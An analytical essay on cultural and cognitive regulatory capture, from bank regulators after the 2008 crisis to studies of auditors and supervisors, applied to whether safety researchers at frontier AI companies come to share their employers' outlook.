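# Cultural and cognitive capture: from bank regulators to safety researchers at AI companies

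## What capture without bribery means

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Most theories explain it by officials' self-interest, such as the desire for a larger budget or a later job in the industry. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, several economists and lawyers argued that bank regulators had ended up serving banks for a different reason. Without being bribed, the regulators had come to see finance much as bankers did, through shared identity, respect for successful people and daily contact. The terms cognitive capture and cultural capture, both from those years, describe parts of this process. They may also apply to the researchers whom AI companies employ to study the dangers of the companies' own products.

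### A late fee in South Dakota

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), starts with a dispute over credit card fees. Barbara Smiley lived in California and had a card from Citibank's bank in South Dakota, which charged her $15 for each month her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. South Dakota allowed such fees, but Smiley argued that California did not, and in 1992 she sued on behalf of the bank's Californian cardholders. Under the National Bank Act of 1864, a national bank may charge customers anywhere the "interest" that its home state permits, so Californian law would not apply if a late fee counted as interest.

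In March 1995, while the suit was in the Californian courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal supervisor of national banks, proposed a rule that defined interest to include late fees. It adopted the rule in February 1996 and backed Citibank before the Supreme Court in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*. More than twenty states supported Smiley, while over a dozen states and the American Bankers Association supported the bank. In June the Court ruled unanimously for Citibank in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), deferring to the agency's definition of interest. Justice Scalia accepted that litigation, including this suit, had prompted the rule, but he thought that irrelevant because the agency had followed the full procedure of public notice and comment.

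The agency had a respectable argument. Its chief counsel, Julie Williams, said in American Banker's *Supreme Court Upholds Nationwide Card Charges* that banks could now charge late payers instead of raising rates for everyone. Consumer advocates answered that banks would move to the states whose rules most favored banks over consumers. Kwak, a critic of the credit card industry, grants that sparing banks from fifty different sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper, and that the agency's lawyers might just have read the statute that way. The regulator did what the banks wanted, during a lawsuit and against the wishes of many states, but one can explain its decision without assuming that anyone was corrupt.

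### Capture as a purchase

Sincere officials play little part in the classic theory of capture. The economist George Stigler argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. In his account, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, measures that hinder substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Industries usually prefer barriers to cash because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

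Stigler tested his theory of regulation on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser in states where the average rail haul was long and trucks threatened the railways least. They were also looser where roads were good and where farmers, a powerful lobby, owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler argued that voters put up with such schemes because voting on each one separately would be far too burdensome. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

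Material capture is a convenient name for cases in which an official or agency stands to gain something of value. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees. Firms may support legislators, who then pressure the agency. An official may hope for a better-paid job at a firm the agency regulates.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, thought that scholars after Stigler had found capture far too easily. Stigler had told them to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it, but every regulation moves money towards somebody, so they could always find a winner. Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only if it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A person who alleges capture therefore has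 to state what the public interest was, in terms that somebody could show to be wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry pushed for this shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss some real cases by this standard, but they think it is much more common for scholars to find capture where there is none.

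Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. The prediction is still striking because Olney expected the commission's outlook to change simply as it aged.

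Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is far rarer. The distinction also applies to companies, where a safety team that has lost some of its independence may still be much better than none.

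### Why the bank regulators fit the definition badly

Regulators' record before the crisis looks damning. The four main federal banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements on structured financial products. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their capital, then hardly used the oversight powers it got in exchange. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection law against nonbank mortgage lenders owned by bank holding companies. In 2003, the Comptroller's office proposed two more rules to override state law and received more than 2,700 comment letters. The great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the agency kept the core of the rules.

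It is much harder to prove that these policies went against the public interest, judged by what people could have known at the time. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Kwak compares this to an American football team that is right to gamble on fourth down even though it fails, though he is very sceptical that the crisis was a freak accident. Serious people argued that free markets would allocate capital better and make credit cheaper. No such argument defends some of the conduct, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision letting the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was. But for much of the deregulation, the industry's position was one of several plausible views of the public interest, and the agencies appear to have believed it. We still need to explain why they kept believing the view that suited the banks.

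### The quarrel at Jackson Hole

The economist Willem Buiter, then at the London School of Economics, gave an early and blunt answer in August 2008, about three weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. He presented *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter 2008) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly symposium for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He compared the Federal Reserve with the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, and ranked the Federal Reserve last both on managing the economy and on preventing the next crisis.

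Buiter's evidence was the Federal Reserve's conduct over the preceding year. "The Fed listens to Wall Street", he wrote, "and believes what it hears". The Fed had lent to investment banks against hard-to-sell securities and let the borrower's clearing bank value them. It had saved the investment bank Bear Stearns and supported other large firms without demanding much in return. On 21 January 2008, with American stock markets closed for a holiday and European shares falling, it decided at an unscheduled meeting to cut its main interest rate by three quarters of a percentage point. Buiter could find no news that might have prompted the cut except the fall in shares and the fear in the financial sector.

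Buiter called this cognitive regulatory capture. Nobody had to buy, blackmail or bribe the officials. They had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversaw on the public's behalf. The usual economic explanation of capture is that an industry's concentrated stake lets it organise, while the public's stake is too diffuse for that. Buiter said he preferred a social-psychological explanation about how small groups behave, but he didn't develop it. He inferred what Federal Reserve officials must have thought from what the Fed did.

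Buiter knew that this was a weak point. Falling share prices make households poorer and can signal a coming slump, so a central bank that doesn't favour shareholders may also cut rates when markets fall. He thought the actual cuts went further than these reasons could justify, but that was a judgement. He also compared three central banks. Only the Federal Reserve supervised banks, and he thought this probably explained why it had done worst at discouraging future recklessness. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three central banks, which differed in many other ways.

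The paper set off the most heated debate of the two days, according to a Bloomberg report that the blog Jesse's Crossroads Cafe (2008) reposted. Stanley Fischer, governor of the Bank of Israel, opened the questions by holding up a fire extinguisher. Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the Federal Reserve, complained of "unguided missiles". Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the formal reply. He thought the Federal Reserve's performance had been "pretty good under the circumstances".

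Blinder made his case with a parable, which the finance blog Credit Writedowns retold in *Ben Bernanke*. A little Dutch boy sees a leak in a dike and is about to plug it with his finger when he remembers his lesson about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. He reasons that the builders did shoddy work and deserve no bailout, and that the people below should not have built on a flood plain. He walks on, the dike bursts, and everyone drowns, including the boy. In the version that Blinder said was circulating at the Federal Reserve, the boy keeps his finger in the hole until help arrives. *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Macroblog, called the defence witty and as forthright as the attack. Buiter's revised paper thanks Blinder in a footnote for showing that one can be "extremely funny and quite wrong on the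 substance".

The joke contains a serious rival explanation. An official who despised bankers would still lend to them in a panic if everyone else would otherwise be ruined with them. The Federal Reserve's actions in an emergency are therefore weak evidence of whether its officials had come to see things as bankers do. The years before the emergency are better evidence, and Blinder criticized the Fed's record in those years. Wrightson's *Blinder, Alan* (2008) records that in March 2008 he gave the former chairman Alan Greenspan "poor marks" for bank supervision and recalled that Greenspan had brushed off warnings about mortgage abuses from a fellow governor, Ned Gramlich. There was no emergency then to explain the neglect. But Greenspan's well-known, lifelong faith in markets would explain it even if bankers had not influenced him.

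### A theory in the regulator's DNA

Adair Turner described such a faith from inside a regulator. He became chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority in September 2008, as the financial system was breaking down. In a 2009 round table in Prospect, he said the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices already reflect the available information, had been "in the DNA of the FSA" and of securities and banking regulators throughout the world. He said the agency assumed it had to identify a particular market failure before it could legitimately intervene. Seeing that a bank's management was out of control was not enough reason to tell it to slow down. He called this "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist" (quoted in Salon, 2009).

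Turner also used the term "cognitive capture" in a 2010 interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*FCIC staff audiotape of interview with Lord Adair Turner*). According to Kwak, he meant supervisors' tendency to work with a bank to solve problems when they should have been enforcing existing rules on it. Daily contact with a bank can produce that habit, whereas staff could have brought a belief in efficient markets with them from university. Turner had some reason to blame a failed theory rather than people who had failed, but he was describing his own institution in detail, and the description reflected badly on it.

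### Channels and states of mind

Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" to describe how officials come to adopt an industry's view. It is "cultural" because it works through unstated shared understandings, and "capture" because the resulting policies can be the same as if someone had paid for them. He describes three channels through which it works, and draws on experiments on ordinary people for each.

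- Identity: regulators more readily adopt the positions of people whom they count as members of their own group.
- Status: regulators more readily adopt the positions of people whom they see as standing above them socially, economically or intellectually.
- Relationships: regulators more readily adopt the positions of people in their social networks.

One meeting can involve all three. Suppose an agency employee meets a lawyer for an investment bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. Each tie could also exist without the others. For example, the employee might firmly see herself as a civil servant on the opposite side from the bank and still meet the lawyer every week at the school gate.

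Cultural capture only partly overlaps with the strict definition. If an industry deliberately cultivates its regulators' sympathies and so pulls them away from a clear public interest, Carpenter and Moss would call that capture. But Kwak also applies the term to less clear disputes, where several policies are defensible and familiarity decides among them. This breadth makes cultural capture very hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, Kwak admitted that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology".

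Cultural capture refers to the channels through which influence passes, while cognitive capture is a state of mind in which officials have adopted the aims, interests and picture of reality of those they oversee. Either can occur without the other. A supervisor who learned in graduate school that markets correct themselves may see the world as a banker does without ever having met one. Another may defer to an impressive banker on a single decision without changing her general outlook. Evidence that somebody shares an industry's view is therefore not enough to show that contact with the industry produced it.

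### Safety insiders

Safety insiders are people an AI company employs to study, test or reduce the dangers of its systems. The ones who matter most work at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Before a release, some test whether they can get a new model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deceiving its users. Others train models to behave as intended, or build the filters and monitors that run once the public has access. Much of what they find goes into the safety reports that companies publish alongside new models.

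Safety researchers at AI companies answer to managers, and through them to a chief executive and a board. The companies' own policies give them a mostly advisory role, in which their findings can lead to a release being stopped but someone else makes that decision. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind has a safety council for advanced AI led by one of its founders, Shane Legg.

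Safety researchers' independence of mind is valuable in roughly the way a bank examiner's is. If they come to see risk as the executives do, both the executives and the public lose the one internal source that might have told the executives something unwelcome. Unlike examiners, safety researchers are employed by the company, often hold equity in it, and have no legal duty to put the public first.

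### Five propositions

Convergence means that a safety insider's views move towards the employer's outlook, whatever the cause. The word is deliberately neutral, since people also change their minds when they learn something. To detect convergence, one has to know what the employer's outlook is. The companies have published the reasoning behind their course of action, and it comes down to about five propositions that a person can accept or reject.

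1. *Advanced AI is coming anyway, so a careful developer does more good at the frontier than by abstaining.* Anthropic puts this most openly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it calls its own existence a calculated bet, and concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably go about this with more caution and less commercial pressure. OpenAI's charter of 2018 gives a cousin of the argument: a company that wants to influence the effects of advanced AI has to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone won't do. Google DeepMind talks more about what AI can do for science and medicine than about the danger of leaving the field to others.

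2. *Good safety research needs frontier models.* Anthropic argued in 2023, in a statement of its core views, that the most serious problems may show up only in systems close to human ability, so that researchers without such systems can't make much progress on them. Google DeepMind's long technical paper on safety, from 2025, assumes that abilities will grow without huge sudden jumps, which is what would let lessons from today's models carry over to later ones.

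3. *Releasing models step by step is safer than holding them back.* This is above all OpenAI's belief. Its 2023 essay on planning for advanced AI argued that society adapts better to a gradual arrival and that the company learns from real use. Anthropic has leaned on it less, and has pointed out that it kept an early version of Claude from the public in 2022.

4. *A company can measure danger well enough to set thresholds in advance and match its safeguards to them.* All three have published frameworks built on this idea. They differ over what to do when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's 2025 text allows it, on certain conditions, to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations that would protect society only if the whole field adopted them. Anthropic, in its 2026 revision,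 separated what it would do alone from what it thought the industry as a whole should do.

5. *Commercial success serves safety.* Revenue pays for computing power and gives a company a say in policy and in the habits of the industry. Anthropic's constitution makes this argument and adds that the company must be willing to give up commercial success if its mission requires it. OpenAI used the need for capital to justify changing its corporate structure. Google DeepMind, which has Alphabet behind it, has had less occasion to make the case.

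A person could reasonably hold some of these views and not others, for example that safety research needs frontier models but that companies release them too fast. Many recruits will have accepted the first view before they applied, since people who reject it have little reason to take the job. Their agreement afterwards is then due to selection. To establish that someone's views changed, one would need to know what they thought of each proposition before joining and ask again some years later.

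## How group identity changes judgement

Group identity might explain why recruits to an AI company change their minds after they join, whereas selection can only explain why they agree with the company when they arrive. Identity is the first of the three channels in Kwak's account of cultural capture. Researchers have studied its effects on several groups whose job is to check on others, including bank supervisors, auditors and nursing-home inspectors.

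Kwak tells a story from 2010, when the team setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they came from the institution's regulator. The main regulators of big American banks keep staff on the premises, so this person was used to the bank's employees but not to the visitors from Washington. The remark is a clear case of social identification, which means seeing a group as part of who you are, so that you call it "we". It may have been a slip of the tongue, though, and it isn't evidence of how strictly the speaker examined the bank.

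### From belonging to judging

Everyone belongs to several groups at once. A bank examiner may be a civil servant, an economist, a former banker and a parent at a school many bankers' children attend. *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014) distinguishes the strength of an identity, which is how far it forms part of someone's sense of self, from its salience, which is how much it stands out in a particular situation. Which identity affects a decision depends on both. An examiner may care a great deal about being a public servant but not have it in mind while working in the bank's offices, with the bank's staff, on the bank's problem.

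A salient identity brings expectations about how members of the group should behave. In *Economics and Identity*, the economists Akerlof and Kranton (2000) call these expectations prescriptions. People follow them mostly to protect their self-image rather than for fear of punishment, and they feel anxious when they break one, even if nobody is watching.

Kwak applies this to the dispute over late fees, using two hypothetical regulators who both want to make ordinary people better off. One sees herself as an economically sophisticated steward of efficient markets, the other as a defender of the "little guy" against faceless corporations. The first will more readily accept that classifying late fees as interest makes credit cheaper, even if she doesn't like bankers, because the argument suits the kind of official she thinks she is.

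Identity can then make her trust members of her group more, so that an assurance from them persuades her more than the same assurance from an outsider. It can also make her want stronger evidence before she acts against them.

Experiments show how little it takes for people to favour their own group. Akerlof and Kranton recount the Robbers Cave study, in which researchers kept two groups of eleven-year-old boys apart for a week at a summer camp in Oklahoma. Each group developed its own norms. When the groups met for a tournament in the second week, the boys called each other names and fought. The tournament gave them something to fight over, but later experiments found favouritism without any contest. Experimenters assigned people at random to a label such as "even" or "odd", and the participants gave larger rewards to those who shared their label, even when their choices were anonymous and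 did not affect their own pay. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

Kwak draws on newer studies of the same kind. In one, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more often and punished them less. In another, participants trusted members of their own group more and were more trustworthy towards them. A third studied real groups, the platoons of a training programme for Swiss officers. The programme had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so friends could not choose to be together, but trainees still trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons.

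Random assignment makes these results good evidence that membership itself causes favouritism. They are weaker evidence about regulators, because the participants mostly divided small sums of money or decided whether to trust a stranger with some. A regulator deciding whether a bank has enough capital has a file of evidence to consult and a professional duty to get it right.

### Putting a price on disagreement

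Economists usually describe a person's choices with a utility function, a formula for how much the person values each outcome. Akerlof and Kranton add identity to it. For a person j, they write

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

where aⱼ stands for j's own actions, a₋ⱼ for everyone else's and Iⱼ for j's identity or self-image. The first two are standard, since what people do determines what they get to consume. The new term has its own formula:

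Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P)

Here cⱼ is how j sorts herself and others into social categories, εⱼ is her given characteristics, and P is the prescriptions for each category. Her self-image improves if her category has high status, if she resembles its ideal member, and if she and others follow the prescriptions. Akerlof and Kranton don't assume that she is aware of any of this.

An invented example shows the effect of the extra term. A reviewer at an AI company looks at a test result that may reveal a real problem. Flagging a real problem is worth 10 to her, a false alarm is worth −5, and saying nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the problem is real, flagging is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 on average, so she should flag whenever p is above 1/3.

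If she feels part of the team launching the model and flagging seems disloyal, its value to her drops by 3 whether or not she is right. Flagging is then worth 15p − 8, and the threshold rises to 8/15, or about 0.53. If she instead thinks of herself as a member of a profession that exists to find faults, and flagging adds 2 to her self-image, it is worth 15p − 3 and the threshold falls to 0.20.

At a probability of 0.4, the reviewer with no identity at stake and the professional would both flag the result, but the loyal team member would let it pass, even though she read the evidence the same way. At 0.9 all three would flag it, and at 0.1 none would. Identity penalties of this size therefore change the decision only when the evidence is middling, although a penalty above 10 would keep the loyal team member silent even if she were certain. The professional isn't ideal either, because she flags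 results at probabilities between 0.20 and 0.33, where the original payoffs favour silence.

In that example, identity changed how the reviewer acted on a probability, whereas trust would change the probability itself. Suppose she starts with a 0.50 probability that the problem is real, and a developer assures her that the result is harmless. She thinks developers give such assurances 90% of the time when a result is harmless and 60% of the time when the problem is real. Her probability drops to 0.40, and she still flags the result if identity hasn't raised her threshold. If she trusts developers more, and thinks they wrongly reassure people only 20% of the time, her probability drops to 0.18 and she doesn't flag it. A survey of her beliefs would detect the effect of trust but could easily miss the effect of identity, because the team member with a threshold of 0.53 may privately hold the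 same view of the risk as everyone else.

Akerlof and Kranton also model what happens between colleagues. Everybody in their prototype model thinks of themselves as Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. Someone who would rather do Activity Two gains V by doing it but loses Iₛ in self-image. The person she is paired with loses Iₒ, because her choice unsettles that person's own sense of being Green. That person can recover the loss by retaliating, but then the retaliator loses c and the offender loses L.

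If Iₛ is larger than V, she conforms even without the threat of retaliation. If V is larger than Iₛ, her choice depends on whether the other person would retaliate. If retaliating would leave that person worse off than putting up with the offence, they let the matter go and she does as she likes. If it would leave them better off, she expects retaliation, so she conforms if V is less than Iₛ + L and otherwise goes ahead and accepts the consequences. Suppose Activity Two is arguing that a company should delay a launch. An outsider who sees that nobody argues for a delay can't tell whether the staff would feel disloyal doing so, fear their colleagues' reaction, or think the launch is safe.

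### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, tried to measure identification in actual supervisors. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014) reports on an anonymous questionnaire sent to everyone responsible for financial supervision at the central bank, which oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and at the Netherlands' market conduct authority. They analysed 254 responses. On average, the respondents had been supervisors for about six years and had previously worked in finance for 4.9 years.

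The respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements measured identification with the financial sector, including "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" and one about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. Four measured identification with their profession, including "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am" and "I feel strong ties with other supervisors in general". Most respondents did not identify with the financial sector. The average score was 3.2 for the sector, compared with 4.5 for the profession and 4.8 for their own agency.

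Veltrop and de Haan expected years in finance to strengthen identification with finance, and identification to harm performance. They found both links. One standard deviation (a typical spread between people) more earlier experience in finance, or a little over six years, went with 0.18 standard deviations stronger identification. One standard deviation stronger identification went with performance 0.17 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives the effect through identification, which is about 0.03 standard deviations lower performance for each additional standard deviation of experience. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but the effect is tiny.

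The indirect effect varied with how strongly supervisors identified with their profession. It was −0.07 for those one standard deviation below average and −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, for those one standard deviation above. The regression coefficients imply that performance fell by about 0.37 for each unit of identification with finance in the first group, and by only 0.03 in the second. Supervisors could apparently identify with finance without performing worse, as long as they also identified strongly with their own profession.

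The weak point is the measure of performance. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan couldn't match respondents to outside assessments. Instead, they asked respondents how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average answer was 6.1 out of 7. These ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported, which means the two shared about 3% of their variation. Some respondents wouldn't disclose an evaluation.

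The questionnaire also doesn't measure leniency, although Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry are more lenient. A supervisor with a low score on performing her duties might be easy on banks because she still thinks of herself as a banker. Or she might dislike the paperwork, get on badly with her boss or feel out of place at the agency, and expect a poor rating for any of those reasons.

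A further difficulty is that identification with finance and performance had a raw correlation of just −0.05, which could easily be chance. The effect appears only with other variables in the model, and the reason lies mostly in one of them. Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with being a supervisor (a correlation of 0.40), and those who identified with being a supervisor rated their performance higher (0.22). The second tendency hides the harm that the first variable might do. From these three correlations alone, one can calculate the slope for identification with finance when professional identification is held fixed:

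(−0.05 − 0.22 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16

That is nearly all of the published effect. The comparison is legitimate, since it is between two supervisors who care equally about their profession but differ in their attachment to finance. But across both agencies, the people who said "we" when talking about finance did not rate their own work noticeably lower than others rated theirs.

Veltrop and de Haan have a fair answer to part of this objection. People who fill in a whole questionnaire in the same mood can create a false correlation between two of its scales, but this doesn't create a false interaction, and the finding that professional identification weakens the effect is an interaction. They also got the same result with a statistical method that treats years in finance as an outside cause of identification. That method works only if years in finance affect performance solely through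 identification. This assumption is hard to accept, because people with more years in finance also differ from their colleagues in skills, age and reasons for joining.

The survey contains one number about how people change after they join. Supervisors who had served longer identified slightly more with finance (0.14, statistically significant), although Veltrop and de Haan say in their discussion that they found no effect of tenure at the agency. If the number is right, identification may grow through the work. But they surveyed everyone only once, so they can't rule out that people who identified with finance stayed longer, or that the agencies hired a different sort of person ten years earlier.

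### Auditors who say "we"

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors and others, but the company pays them, and they have to know it well to audit it properly. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that they did identify with their clients. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to go along with its preferred position, while those who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) surveyed 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms and also found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to go along with it.

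These outcomes are closer to capture than the Dutch ratings, because they concern siding with the party under inspection. But they come from surveys, in which an auditor may identify with a client because she already agrees with it. An experiment can test whether identifying with a client causes agreement. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, gave auditors cases in which they had no history with the client. Those who identified with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting, unless Bauer had first reminded them of their professional identity. That reminder also made them more sceptical. Shared values were therefore enough to start the effect, without years of contact. A safety researcher who joins a company because she believes in its mission could be affected in the same way from her first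 week.

The thesis on which Bauer's article builds, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, has less clear-cut results. Auditors with a strong professional identity did not agree less with the client, even after a reminder. This conflicts with Bamber and Iyer's survey and suggests that caring about one's profession has little effect unless something in the situation brings it to mind. Client identity had an effect when the accounting question was ambiguous, but the results for an unambiguous question were inconclusive. This roughly fits the threshold example, since identity can affect judgement most when the evidence is middling, but inconclusive results are weak support for that explanation.

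Pressure from clients can also backfire. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes research in which auditors with more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and explicit pressure from the client made the corrections smaller still. But auditors pushed back when they felt that the pressure was too intense and threatened their image of themselves as independent professionals. Crude pressure can apparently remind auditors of their professional identity.

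In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on the objectivity of auditors of private companies. Someone who identifies with an organisation feels at one with it, while someone who is committed to it thinks well of it but remains separate, and may want it to hear bad news for its own good. The distinction matters for any test of capture, because a safety researcher who wants her company to succeed could be its most persistent critic.

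### The auditor on the payroll

Internal auditors are more like safety researchers at AI companies than bank examiners are, because they work for the organisation they check. They look for weaknesses in its controls, such as the rules that stop one person from both ordering goods and approving payment. Burt ran two experiments on internal auditors, and the first found that belonging to the organisation was an advantage.

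In one study, 85 office workers recruited online imagined that they knew of several weaknesses in their organisation's controls. Some imagined dealing with an internal auditor and others with an external one. The first group was more willing to disclose weaknesses, though the groups differed only on the severe ones. Colleagues may therefore tell a well-integrated safety researcher things that they would keep from an outsider. However, the participants were only imagining a conversation, and their jobs were not at risk.

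The second experiment tested whether insiders could judge such information fairly. Burt gave 83 internal auditors and 34 external ones the same list of control weaknesses to rate for severity. Some internal auditors imagined the weaknesses were in their own organisation, and others imagined they were in a sister division that the organisation had just acquired. Half the internal auditors first read a summary of their profession's code of ethics and confirmed that they would follow it.

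Without the reminder of the code, internal auditors judging their own organisation rated the weaknesses as slightly less severe than external auditors did, but the difference fell short of the usual significance standard (p = 0.075, one-sided). Internal auditors who received the reminder rated the weaknesses as clearly more severe than external auditors did, and Burt thought it might have made them too strict. The comparison also depended on auditors identifying less with the imaginary sister division than with their own organisation, and the check for this gave only a marginal result.

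Burt and Libby (2021) published a version of this work, *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, with a similar finding. A more salient professional identity led internal auditors who identified strongly with the organisation to give harsher ratings. Other studies disagree about whether internal auditors are biased at all. Burt cites a study of real audit records in which internal auditors usually classed weaknesses as less severe than external auditors did, and an experiment in which internal auditors were, if anything, less lenient. Working for the organisation under review therefore doesn't reliably make auditors lenient.

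### Attitudes and enforcement

Hardly any of these studies looked at people doing their jobs. Makkai and Braithwaite did examine enforcement, among inspectors of Australian nursing homes. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) reports that capture consisted of three attitudes, and that an inspector could have one without the others. The three were identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness.

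The three also had different origins. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Past employment did not predict identification or sympathy, but the hope of a future job in the industry did. In the Dutch survey, by contrast, earlier years in finance were associated with identification. The link with future jobs also makes material capture harder to distinguish from cultural capture. An inspector who wants to work for a nursing home company may begin to say "we" in anticipation, or may want the job because she already feels that she belongs there.

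The result that most damages the theory is that neither captured attitudes nor movement between agency and industry explained much about how tough inspectors' enforcement was. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait that people acquire from their past. An inspector who sympathises with a struggling home may still write up a broken fire door because the rule is clear. One study of nursing homes can't settle the matter for banks, where the rules leave more room for judgement, but it does mean that a questionnaire showing captured attitudes is not, by itself, evidence of captured decisions.

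Tougher inspectors were also more likely than softer ones to leave the agency over time. This selection can make an agency more lenient even if none of its inspectors change their minds.

### Reminding bankers that they are bankers

If situations matter so much, reminding similar people of different identities should change how they behave. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They asked half the employees about their jobs and the other half about everyday matters such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which outcome could earn them $20 a toss. Those asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those asked about their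 jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time. The same procedure had no such effect on employees in other industries.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the coin task with bankers from the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region in *Heterogeneity in banker identity and its influence on dishonesty* (2019). Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest. The original result may have been partly luck, or "banker" may carry different expectations in different places. Identity theory would predict such differences, but they also make the theory easy to defend after any failed result. Because cheating on a coin toss is different from misjudging a risk in good faith, these experiments are better evidence about the salience of an identity than about capture.

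### What a safety insider might mean by "we"

A safety researcher at an AI company can identify with at least three groups. The first is the company itself, whose models she may take pride in. The second is her profession, which includes colleagues at rival companies, universities and government institutes. The third is the wider movement of people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, many of whom knew each other before the companies hired them.

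A safety researcher at an AI company may have a better starting point than a bank regulator. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who probably joined with strong views about protecting the environment and expect themselves to act on them. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had protecting customers as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect them. Safety researchers who joined because they feared AI resemble the environmental officials. However, Kwak notes an objection from two legal scholars, Bagley and Revesz, who argue that ideology motivates agency staff less than careers, good work and professional standards do.

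These identities can also overlap. If the company presents itself as the movement's best hope, a researcher who is loyal to the movement can become loyal to the company and adopt its outlook without feeling that she has changed sides. The company may not intend this. Kwak cites later work by Akerlof and Kranton, who argue that employees work harder when they see themselves as insiders, and a manager may foster team spirit for that reason alone.

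The Dutch questionnaire would need little rewording.

| Identity | Possible items for a safety insider |
| --- | --- |
| Company | "When someone criticises this company, it feels like a personal insult." "When I talk about the company, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'." |
| Profession | "Being a safety researcher is an important part of who I am." "I feel strong ties with safety researchers at other organisations." |
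| Safety movement | "When someone criticises the AI safety movement, it feels like a personal insult." "When I talk about people who worry about AI risk, I usually say 'we'." |

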